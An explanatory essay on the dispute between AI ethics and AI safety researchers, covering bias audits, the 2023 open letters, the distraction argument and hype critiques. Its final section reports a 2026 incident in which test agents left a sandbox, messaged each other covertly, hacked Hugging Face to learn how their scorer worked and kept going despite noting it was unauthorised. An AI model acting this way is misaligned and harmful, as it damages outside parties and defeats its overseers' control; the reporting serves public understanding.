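# Whether AI ethics and AI safety are opposed or can be pursued together

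## Who the two communities are and how their dispute began

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and campaigners who want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. For about ten years they have argued publicly over which harms deserve attention. People in AI ethics study present harms, the damage that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or groups, such as discrimination, surveillance, abuse of workers, and decisions for which nobody is accountable. People in AI safety study accidents, misuse and loss of control. They focus mostly on catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. Some of them concentrate on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers use "AI safety" more broadly to mean the prevention of any harm from AI, and not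 everyone whom journalists call an AI ethicist accepts the label.

### AI ethics

A typical AI ethics study tests a commercial product to see which people it fails. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, so they built a new collection, balanced by gender and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. When tested on it, the programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

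The paper appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held in New York in February 2018 and now called FAccT. The organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law (ACM FAccT, 2018). The conference grew out of smaller workshops and covers much more than measuring bias. ACM FAccT's organisers also want papers on economic incentives, the distribution of power, and whether a computer should make a given decision at all.

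A second conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), started in the same year. It is not exclusive to either side. For example, its proceedings include a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on how current AI might contribute to existential risk.

The field has depended heavily on the companies it criticises. The linguist Emily Bender told MIT Technology Review, in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), that many of the field's leading experts worked at large technology firms because that is where the money is. She doubted that the resulting incentives were good for science.

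### AI safety

The worry behind AI safety is much older than either conference. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine able to design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent years arguing that such a machine would not share human aims unless somebody worked out how to instill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Baum credits the book's sober tone and remarks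 by several celebrities with making outsiders suddenly willing to take the subject seriously.

All of this concerned machines that nobody had built. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, connected these concerns to the machine learning that engineers were already doing. It set out five problems that researchers could study by experiment: how to stop a system from causing damage on the way to its goal, how to stop it from gaming the measure of its success, how to supervise it when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how to let it try new actions safely, and how to help it cope with conditions unlike those of its training. Much research of this kind is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Part of the dispute is about whose aims these should be.

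Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a given sum or career does the most good. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) note in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that Open Philanthropy, the movement's large grant-maker, gave scale as its reason for prioritizing advanced AI, since it was more interested, other things being equal, in developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply.

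That priority often rests on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Baum, who works on global catastrophes himself, gives the argument that if all lives count equally, then future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are lives today. Anything that might change the whole course of civilisation then outweighs almost everything else, even if its probability is small. He acknowledges that the result can look harsh. Racial bias in American criminal sentencing may have little effect on the very long run, so a strict longtermist would pass over it, based on the same principle of equality that leads other people to fight it.

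### From a blind spot to two camps, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016 *Nature* published an article by the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year. Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed to a "blind spot". Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI systems, but researchers had no agreed method for assessing the systems' effects on people over time. Companies dealt with embarrassments as they arose. Designers consulted likely users about their values, usually on the assumption that the system would go ahead. Commentators ran thought experiments, among which Crawford and Calo counted both the self-driving car that must choose whom to kill and the superhuman machine that destroys its makers.

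They also wanted "social-systems analysis", the study of an AI system together with the institutions around it. One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further treatment. Someone who looked only at the model would have had trouble seeing why it went wrong.

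Crawford and Calo called all the existing approaches valuable, including thought experiments, but said that even together they fell short. The line printed above their article is blunter: fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Earlier that year, Crawford had written in a *New York Times* op-ed that warnings about superhuman machines had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

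Baum (2016) soon responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, urging both sides to work on measures that would help with near and distant dangers alike. His later paper called the sides "presentists" and "futurists". The presentists included Crawford, who objected that discriminatory tools were already in use, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought the future was too uncertain to work on and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Someone could hold Ng's view without caring about discrimination, and Baum observed that many AI researchers saw the social effects of their work as somebody else's job. The dispute over timing therefore hid another, between people who wanted AI to serve society and people who wanted to get on with building it.

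Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) likewise described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and called the perceived disconnect between their subjects a mistake. They argued that current decisions about research and policy would shape the long run, and that people working on immediate problems could draw on the long-term camp's practice in forecasting.

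The event that did most to shape the ethics community in these years had little to do with the safety community. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team and co-author of *Gender Shades*, announced that the company had forced her out. The conflict was over a draft paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, the programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from Bender, one of its six authors, and found four main risks in it:

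- Training takes so much electricity and money that rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change falls hardest on marginalised communities.
- The training text is too large for anyone to document, so abusive language gets in and people with little presence online drop out.
- Work on ever larger language models has an opportunity cost, because it takes effort away from models that might achieve understanding or that need less data.
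- Fluent text fools people. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and the police arrested him.

Accounts of Gebru's departure differ. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and that Google had received it only a day before its submission to a conference. He also said Gebru had told the company she would resign unless it met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate her last day after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she came back. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

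The paper's third point matters most for the later dispute. In 2020 Gebru and Bender were already arguing that enthusiasm for one kind of AI research left other kinds short of resources, and they were criticizing the companies. Three years later they made a similar argument against people who feared the companies' products for other reasons.

By August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper could ask in Vox whether the two groups got along and answer "Hahaha, no." In her telling, the ethicists thought that alignment researchers ignored real problems in favour of imagined ones, and often did not know what the ethicists were working on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceded part of this in public: some people in long-term policy, he wrote, tended to ignore or minimise immediate harms. Many alignment researchers, for their part, saw the ethics work at big laboratories as public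 relations that left the direction of AI development untouched. (They said the same about plenty of alignment work.)

Piper found this odd, because the two groups were often working on similar problems. A method for seeing what goes on inside a model would help catch both discrimination and deception. Climate scientists who study today's heat waves do not usually attack colleagues who model the worst case a century from now. She suggested that when public attention and resources feel scarce, a rival project looks like a threat. She offered this explanation as an instinct and had no data for it.

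### The letters of 2023

The quarrel became international news with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Meanwhile, policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to absorb the economic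 and political shock. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and has 31,810 signatures.

The institute cited a list of research to support the letter's opening claim, that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The list included both "Stochastic Parrots" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors were displeased. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter took questionable ideas for granted in a way that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation,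 which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply on 31 March through Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had made these themselves in 2021. They argued that everything else was couched in "fearmongering and AI hype". In their view, talk of powerful digital minds misleads people about what the software is and shifts responsibility from the companies that build a product onto the product. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology. They also responded to a footnote in the letter that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, noting that eugenics had done actual harm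 and was still doing it.

Instead of the pause, they asked for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their systems produce. They wanted the people most affected to have a say: migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, artists whose work the companies had taken, and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs.

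Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is about half right. The letter does not mention the exploitation of workers or the taking of data, the first harm on their list. It does address synthetic media, in its passages on propaganda and watermarks, and its signatories say that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the reply quotes with approval. Both lists of demands include watermarking and developer liability. They differ on the pause itself, public money for technical safety research, disclosure, and the voice of affected groups.

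On the same day, the institute published its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour and environmental degradation all "deeply concerning", and pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against such harms. They wrote, "These are not mutually exclusive challenges." This answers the accusation of indifference but leaves open how anyone should divide limited effort between the challenges. The list of present harms also came after the criticism, in a separate document.

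Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The chief executives of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No one from Meta's leadership signed, nor did anyone from Amazon or from Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked.

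The signatories did not ask for a pause or a particular law, and they did not rank extinction above discrimination. A person could sign and continue auditing face recognition. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to address future risks as well. But the widely reported sentence named extinction as the only risk from AI, and the men building the systems had signed it. In June, an editorial in *Nature* sided with the critics.

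### Whether there was a schism

By then reporters were describing a schism between AI safety and AI ethics. Bender objected to the word in a blog post, the opening of which OODA Loop reproduced. She argued that a schism implies something "that once was a whole and now is broken apart", and that the two groups had never been a whole. Her description of them was not neutral. She said one group was making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" while the other was addressing actual harms.

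She is largely right about the history. Good was writing half a century before the first FAccT conference, and the two communities grew up with different founding texts and mostly different sources of money. Baum does describe an earlier split, when most AI researchers gave up on human-level machines and turned to narrow applications, but that split was among engineers. The critics of biased software came later and mostly from outside that group. Still, we can infer little from these separate origins about whether the two communities can work together now.

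The labels also leave out many people. Baum noted from the start that some experts think attention should go to both existing AI and radically transformative AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone study the long-run effects of fairly ordinary systems, work they place between the two communities. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes "two overlapping communities" with a good deal of goodwill between them, and warns that sorting people into two boxes makes conflict worse. It also mentions the accelerationists, who belong to neither community and want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Its account of the quarrel relies heavily on press articles, blogs and social media, where the angriest people write most. Co-authorship counts are a better guide to how separately the two communities work.

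### Four meanings of opposition

People who say AI ethics and AI safety are opposed can mean several different things, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

People who call AI ethics and AI safety opposed may mean that the two hold contradictory beliefs, so that if one side is right about the facts, the other must be wrong. Most of their central claims do not contradict each other. Face recognition can fail darker-skinned women today, and a later system can still escape human control. The two sides do contradict each other on how capable AI is and may become. The *Stochastic Parrots* group called "powerful digital minds" imaginary, while the Future of Life Institute assumed that they are possible and perhaps close.

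People who call AI ethics and AI safety opposed may mean that the two have different priorities. Two people can accept that both dangers are real and still disagree about which matters more, because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is or how much weight to give people not yet born.

Or they may mean that the two sides compete for a fixed pool of money, attention and political will, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Crawford implied this in 2016, and Piper made it her explanation in 2022. The argument depends on the pool being fixed, which has to be checked with experiments and budget data. Alarm about one danger might equally make people more alert to the other.

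Finally, they may mean that the remedies conflict, because a law or technical safeguard that reduces one kind of harm might increase the other. Even people who think each other's fears are foolish may want the same remedy, as both sides wanted watermarks in March 2023.

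## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In 2016 Kate Crawford complained that fear of superhuman machines distracted from existing problems, and her argument became a standard reply to the open letters of 2023. People can make this argument and still accept that AI might one day kill everyone.

In June 2023, about a month after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, a comparison the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), where he attacks the editorial. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial as arguing that stories about an all-powerful machine push countries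 into a race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued, according to the same summary, that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and exclude people with other knowledge. Timnit Gebru made a more personal charge, also in June 2023, at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, where she called the warnings a diversion by people who had themselves invested heavily in AI companies.

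Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's DAIR Institute, and Emily Bender set out the argument at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the magazine printed in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Their list of real harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They argued that company laboratories publish claims about their models that nobody outside can test, because the companies keep the training data secret, and that people who fear catastrophe then cite those claims, drawing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Their example was the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender considered toothless.

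Critics were still making the argument in late 2026. That September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world had made things worse. In November TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported the distraction argument as one of the current positions on how to regulate AI.

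The same TVW report mentions AI models that broke out of containment during testing and hacked into real companies. Such a break-in is a present harm, even if the people who worry about it most are those who worry about extinction. "Hypothetical" therefore describes their subject less well than it did when *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023.

### Three claims under one name

Some critics mean that extinction talk changes what ordinary people worry about. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who put it this way. Mollick said that of course people should worry about the apocalypse. His fear was that once the public panic is about AI killing us all, nobody will be able to talk about anything else, and he had "1,000 other things" in mind, beginning with jobs. (Some of his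 other things were benefits, such as better tutoring and health care, so present harm is not all that critics think extinction talk crowds out.)

Researchers can test this claim by showing some people a story about extinction and others a neutral one, then asking both groups how much they worry about discrimination or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi have run experiments of this kind and found that talk of extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. Their result does not establish whether such talk distracts people in a ministry or at a summit, where a few people choose the subjects for everyone else.

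The institutional version of the argument concerns which problems public bodies take up and whom they invite to discuss them. A minister can worry about both extinction and present harm and still put only one of them on the agenda. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google, complained in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that the talk of a slowdown in September 2026 was confined to a group of large companies, which assumed they could set the pace for everyone. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that a focus on hypothetical future machines and rivalry between states pushes discrimination and opaque decisions into the background. She added that when AI is treated only as a security issue, officials can take decisions about it out of public debate.

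Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues gave the strongest version of the institutional argument in a 2024 paper, *Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models*. They argued that the most prominent international initiatives, such as the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on technical safety and catastrophic risk, even though researchers had documented a wide range of harms from large AI models, including discriminatory output, privacy violations, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. They called this a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks, and proposed a map of 14 categories of harm to help close it.

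The gap does not depend on bad faith or on the public losing interest in discrimination, and it could sustain itself. If a government sets up a body to test models for dangerous capabilities, it will hire people who can run such tests, and their results will supply the evidence for the next meeting. Evidence about a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off comes from case files and testimony, which such a body has no reason to collect. To test the institutional version of the argument, researchers would have to compare institutions' agendas, guest lists, budgets and staffing before and after extinction became a political subject. They would also need to estimate what those institutions would have done otherwise, which is harder.

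Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Gebru described a legal motive that October, in an interview that Goodman (2026) introduced in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. In her account, company leaders could be discussing faulty, unreliable products, for which existing law might hold them liable, but they instead market the products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

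The claim that AI companies talk about extinction to avoid other subjects is about intentions, so public speeches are poor evidence for it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an opinion article, compares AI companies to the tobacco industry, whose own documents exposed its efforts to weaken public health measures. Similar proof about AI would be a memo or lobbying record in which a company plans to use extinction as a distraction. Even then, the plan might have failed, and sincere warnings can distract people just as well, so researchers would have to measure the effect separately from the motive.

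### Four effects and three questions

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews, because they found that its makers had rarely developed it in academic work. They do not attribute the reconstruction to any one critic. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
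- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

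One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute has an obvious interest in the answer. Readers can check the reasoning, but that interest can influence which examples a writer picks, and much of the case depends on them.

The paper accepts that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but it finds no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. It argues that ChatGPT more likely drew in investors and that the boom then frightened people. The dates support this explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the open letters came the following spring. The paper adds that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Extra money might also make present harms worse by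 putting more faulty systems into use. That would be a good reason to object to the hype, but a different one from the claim that it distracts from present harms.

The evidence about executives is more mixed. Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent, but point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement. They attribute the executives' influence to money and power, which tobacco and energy companies also had, although those industries usually played down their risks. They concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from current harms, but think that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulation.

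An event in September 2026 tests this argument better than any earlier evidence. After weeks of public alarm about extinction, President Trump announced a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House alongside Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. This looks very much like the effect that critics describe. But TVW reports that Trump had also signed orders limiting state regulation of AI and had stressed the need to beat China, and the interviewer in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* said that Trump calls the threat from AI a hoax. He therefore had reasons unrelated to fear of extinction to avoid binding rules. The alarm probably did not produce his policy, though it may have given the executives an occasion to join him in announcing it.

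The paper is weakest on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Its evidence against this is that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and Google took the feature offline. But the images were already a public embarrassment, so his response is weak evidence of which risks companies raise when they have a choice. The paper also cites a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. It concludes that OpenAI was suppressing discussion of all harms, not using extinction as a decoy. But a company could silence its employees on specific faults while its chief executive talks about distant risks. To test whether companies steer discussion this way, somebody would need to count how often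 present and future risks appear in a large sample of company statements.

Swoboda and colleagues do have a good argument that companies would be foolish to use talk of extinction as a diversion, because frightened voters and politicians might demand more regulation. There is some support for this. According to the same Between The Lines interview, by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI.

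The paper gives cases in which politicians dealt with present harms while the talk of extinction was at its height. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it ignored smaller, specialised systems that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These cases refute the claim that politicians legislate only for the future. But they come from only two American governments, all before 2025, and a list of what passed doesn't show which proposals never got a hearing. The paper accepts that distraction could happen if lawmakers wrote rules that applied only once AI reached some future level of ability.

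They conclude that the claims in the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". This fairly describes the evidence critics had offered. But their reconstruction of the argument includes more than critics need to prove. It would be enough to show that talk of extinction had a single effect that pulled effort away from present harms.

The larger problem is that the evidence Swoboda and colleagues cite doesn't rule out distraction. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organisations still received funding. But ChatGPT made people more interested in everything about AI, and interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues themselves attribute the simultaneous rise in investment and fear to ChatGPT,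 and the same explanation works for the rise in fear and in concern about ethics.

### When attention is a fixed pool

Alarm about extinction can reduce the share of an institution's AI time that goes to present harms and still increase the hours spent on them, if the total can grow enough. Suppose a committee spends ten hours a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. If the alarm cuts that share from 80% to 50% and the total stays the same, the committee spends five hours on present harms. If the alarm also doubles the total, the committee spends ten hours on them.

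The critics' argument is strong when applied to summits, because the organisers have a set number of sessions and seats, and a session on engineered viruses uses time that could have gone to one on police software. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, emphasised existential risk, but they defend the choice. They say an international meeting should deal with global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution and habitat loss. That comparison works only if present harms are mostly local, and many are not. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender described the contractors who label disturbing material for AI companies as "locked in a global race to the bottom" on pay and conditions. No single government can easily solve that problem, so it is a natural subject for a summit.

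Legislators' time is also limited, but the same work can sometimes address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Price argues that AI regulation has to deal with near and distant risks anyway. Unlike his opponents, he concludes from the scarcity of time and money that having separate specialists for each is wasteful. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, went further in their 2023 TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Some measures do more for both than others. Swoboda and colleagues mention that removing bias and toxic language from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms and look useless to someone worried about extinction.

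Over a few years, governments can also hire staff and create committees, and newspapers can assign more reporters to AI. Public attention is limited, but AI's share of it can grow, so the time spent on extinction might come from tax policy or sport rather than from face recognition. A claim about distraction that was true of one summit in 2023 may therefore be false of a government over a decade.

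Alarm about future AI sometimes wins an audience for people who work on present harms, but also takes up part of their time with that audience. In September 2026, the radio programme Between The Lines interviewed Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology because of the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. Bogen works on the effects of AI that people already live with. Asked about the danger of ever more powerful systems, she spent the opening of the interview explaining a fear common among people close to the companies, that AI will soon do the research to improve itself. She then said that her organisation did not focus on that threat, and turned to the technology already in people's lives. In both cases, she said, companies were deciding too fast to ask whether they should go ahead.

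## The charge that warnings of catastrophe are hype

People who dismiss talk of extinction as hype mostly doubt the danger itself. They use the word for three separate claims: that AI systems cannot do what the warnings assume, that companies spread the warnings to sell products or win rules that suit them, and that the people who give the warnings are sincere but mistaken. Tests and incidents can settle much of the dispute about what AI systems can do, but they provide little evidence about motives. How people act when a warning costs them money is better evidence of their motives.

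### Whether the systems work

Doubts about what AI can do started with ordinary products. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that the AI systems organisations use often do not work. According to the paper, developers build systems haphazardly and promote them deceptively, and scholars, journalists and policymakers then discuss whether the systems are ethical without first asking whether they work. A program that cannot tell good job applicants from bad ones is still useless after an engineer has equalised its error rates for men and women. The paper used case studies to classify such failures, and argued that policymakers and organisations overlook some remedies when they assume that a product works.

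This was partly a criticism of AI ethics, whose researchers had worked hard to make systems fair. It concerned products in use by 2022, so it is poor evidence about what the best experimental model can do in 2026, and even an unreliable system can be dangerous.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna extended the doubt to the whole technology in *The AI Con*, a 2025 book that went to press in late 2024. In *Beyond the Hype*, they say the book is about the hype around AI, whose interests it serves, and the harm done under its cover. According to a review in Eye magazine, they treat "AI" as a marketing term. Much of their case rests on the difference between language and thinking. People know one another largely through language, so they find it hard not to imagine a mind behind fluent text, even when a program produced it by predicting words. The book divides believers in AI into "boosters", who promise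 wonders, and "doomers", who expect disaster. Bender and Hanna think the doomers add to the hype because they too exaggerate the technology's importance.

The argument about language works well against someone who infers a mind from a chatbot's conversation, but less well against a forecast of what the software will do, because a program can find a security flaw whether or not it understands anything. DeLong (2025), in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, praised the pairing of doomers and boomers but objected to the word "just" in "it's just kernel smoothing". Kernel smoothing is an old statistical method that estimates a value from nearby examples. He wrote that if so simple a method can do all this, the results are very impressive, and that nobody expected them.

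Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made a different case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly and under human direction. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from people and firms adopting those products. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They also argue that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

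They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities for it. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics" and that he was glad people were researching threats to humanity. He disagrees with the people giving warnings mainly about speed and control, while Bender and Hanna disagree with them about what the technology is.

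### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

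OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Some had impossible tasks, because the software could not be broken in the way the task required. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found a route to the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws.

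METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although early reports described the attack as the theft of an answer key. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but in their logs they assumed that the scorer would reject an answer found by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Agents also noted in the logs that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then continued.

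Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered its part several days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

METR's investigation was only partly independent. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

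Other cases came to light later. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions one involving RubyGems in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* links to a report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents misbehaved more than the companies first described.

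The incident is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only imitate competence. OpenAI's figures are also evidence against that view. Before the incident, its models had between them produced correct answers to 700 of the test's 898 tasks. ITPro also reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, a then-unreleased model, after it passed the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability. That threshold, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Both results are OpenAI's measurements of its own products, but Hugging Face had no reason to invent the break-in.

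AI agents are still often unreliable, however. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a 2026 paper on the gap between what agents can do and what they do dependably, and an August essay arguing from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Raji and colleagues' complaint about products that fail therefore still holds, but it does not show that the same technology is harmless.

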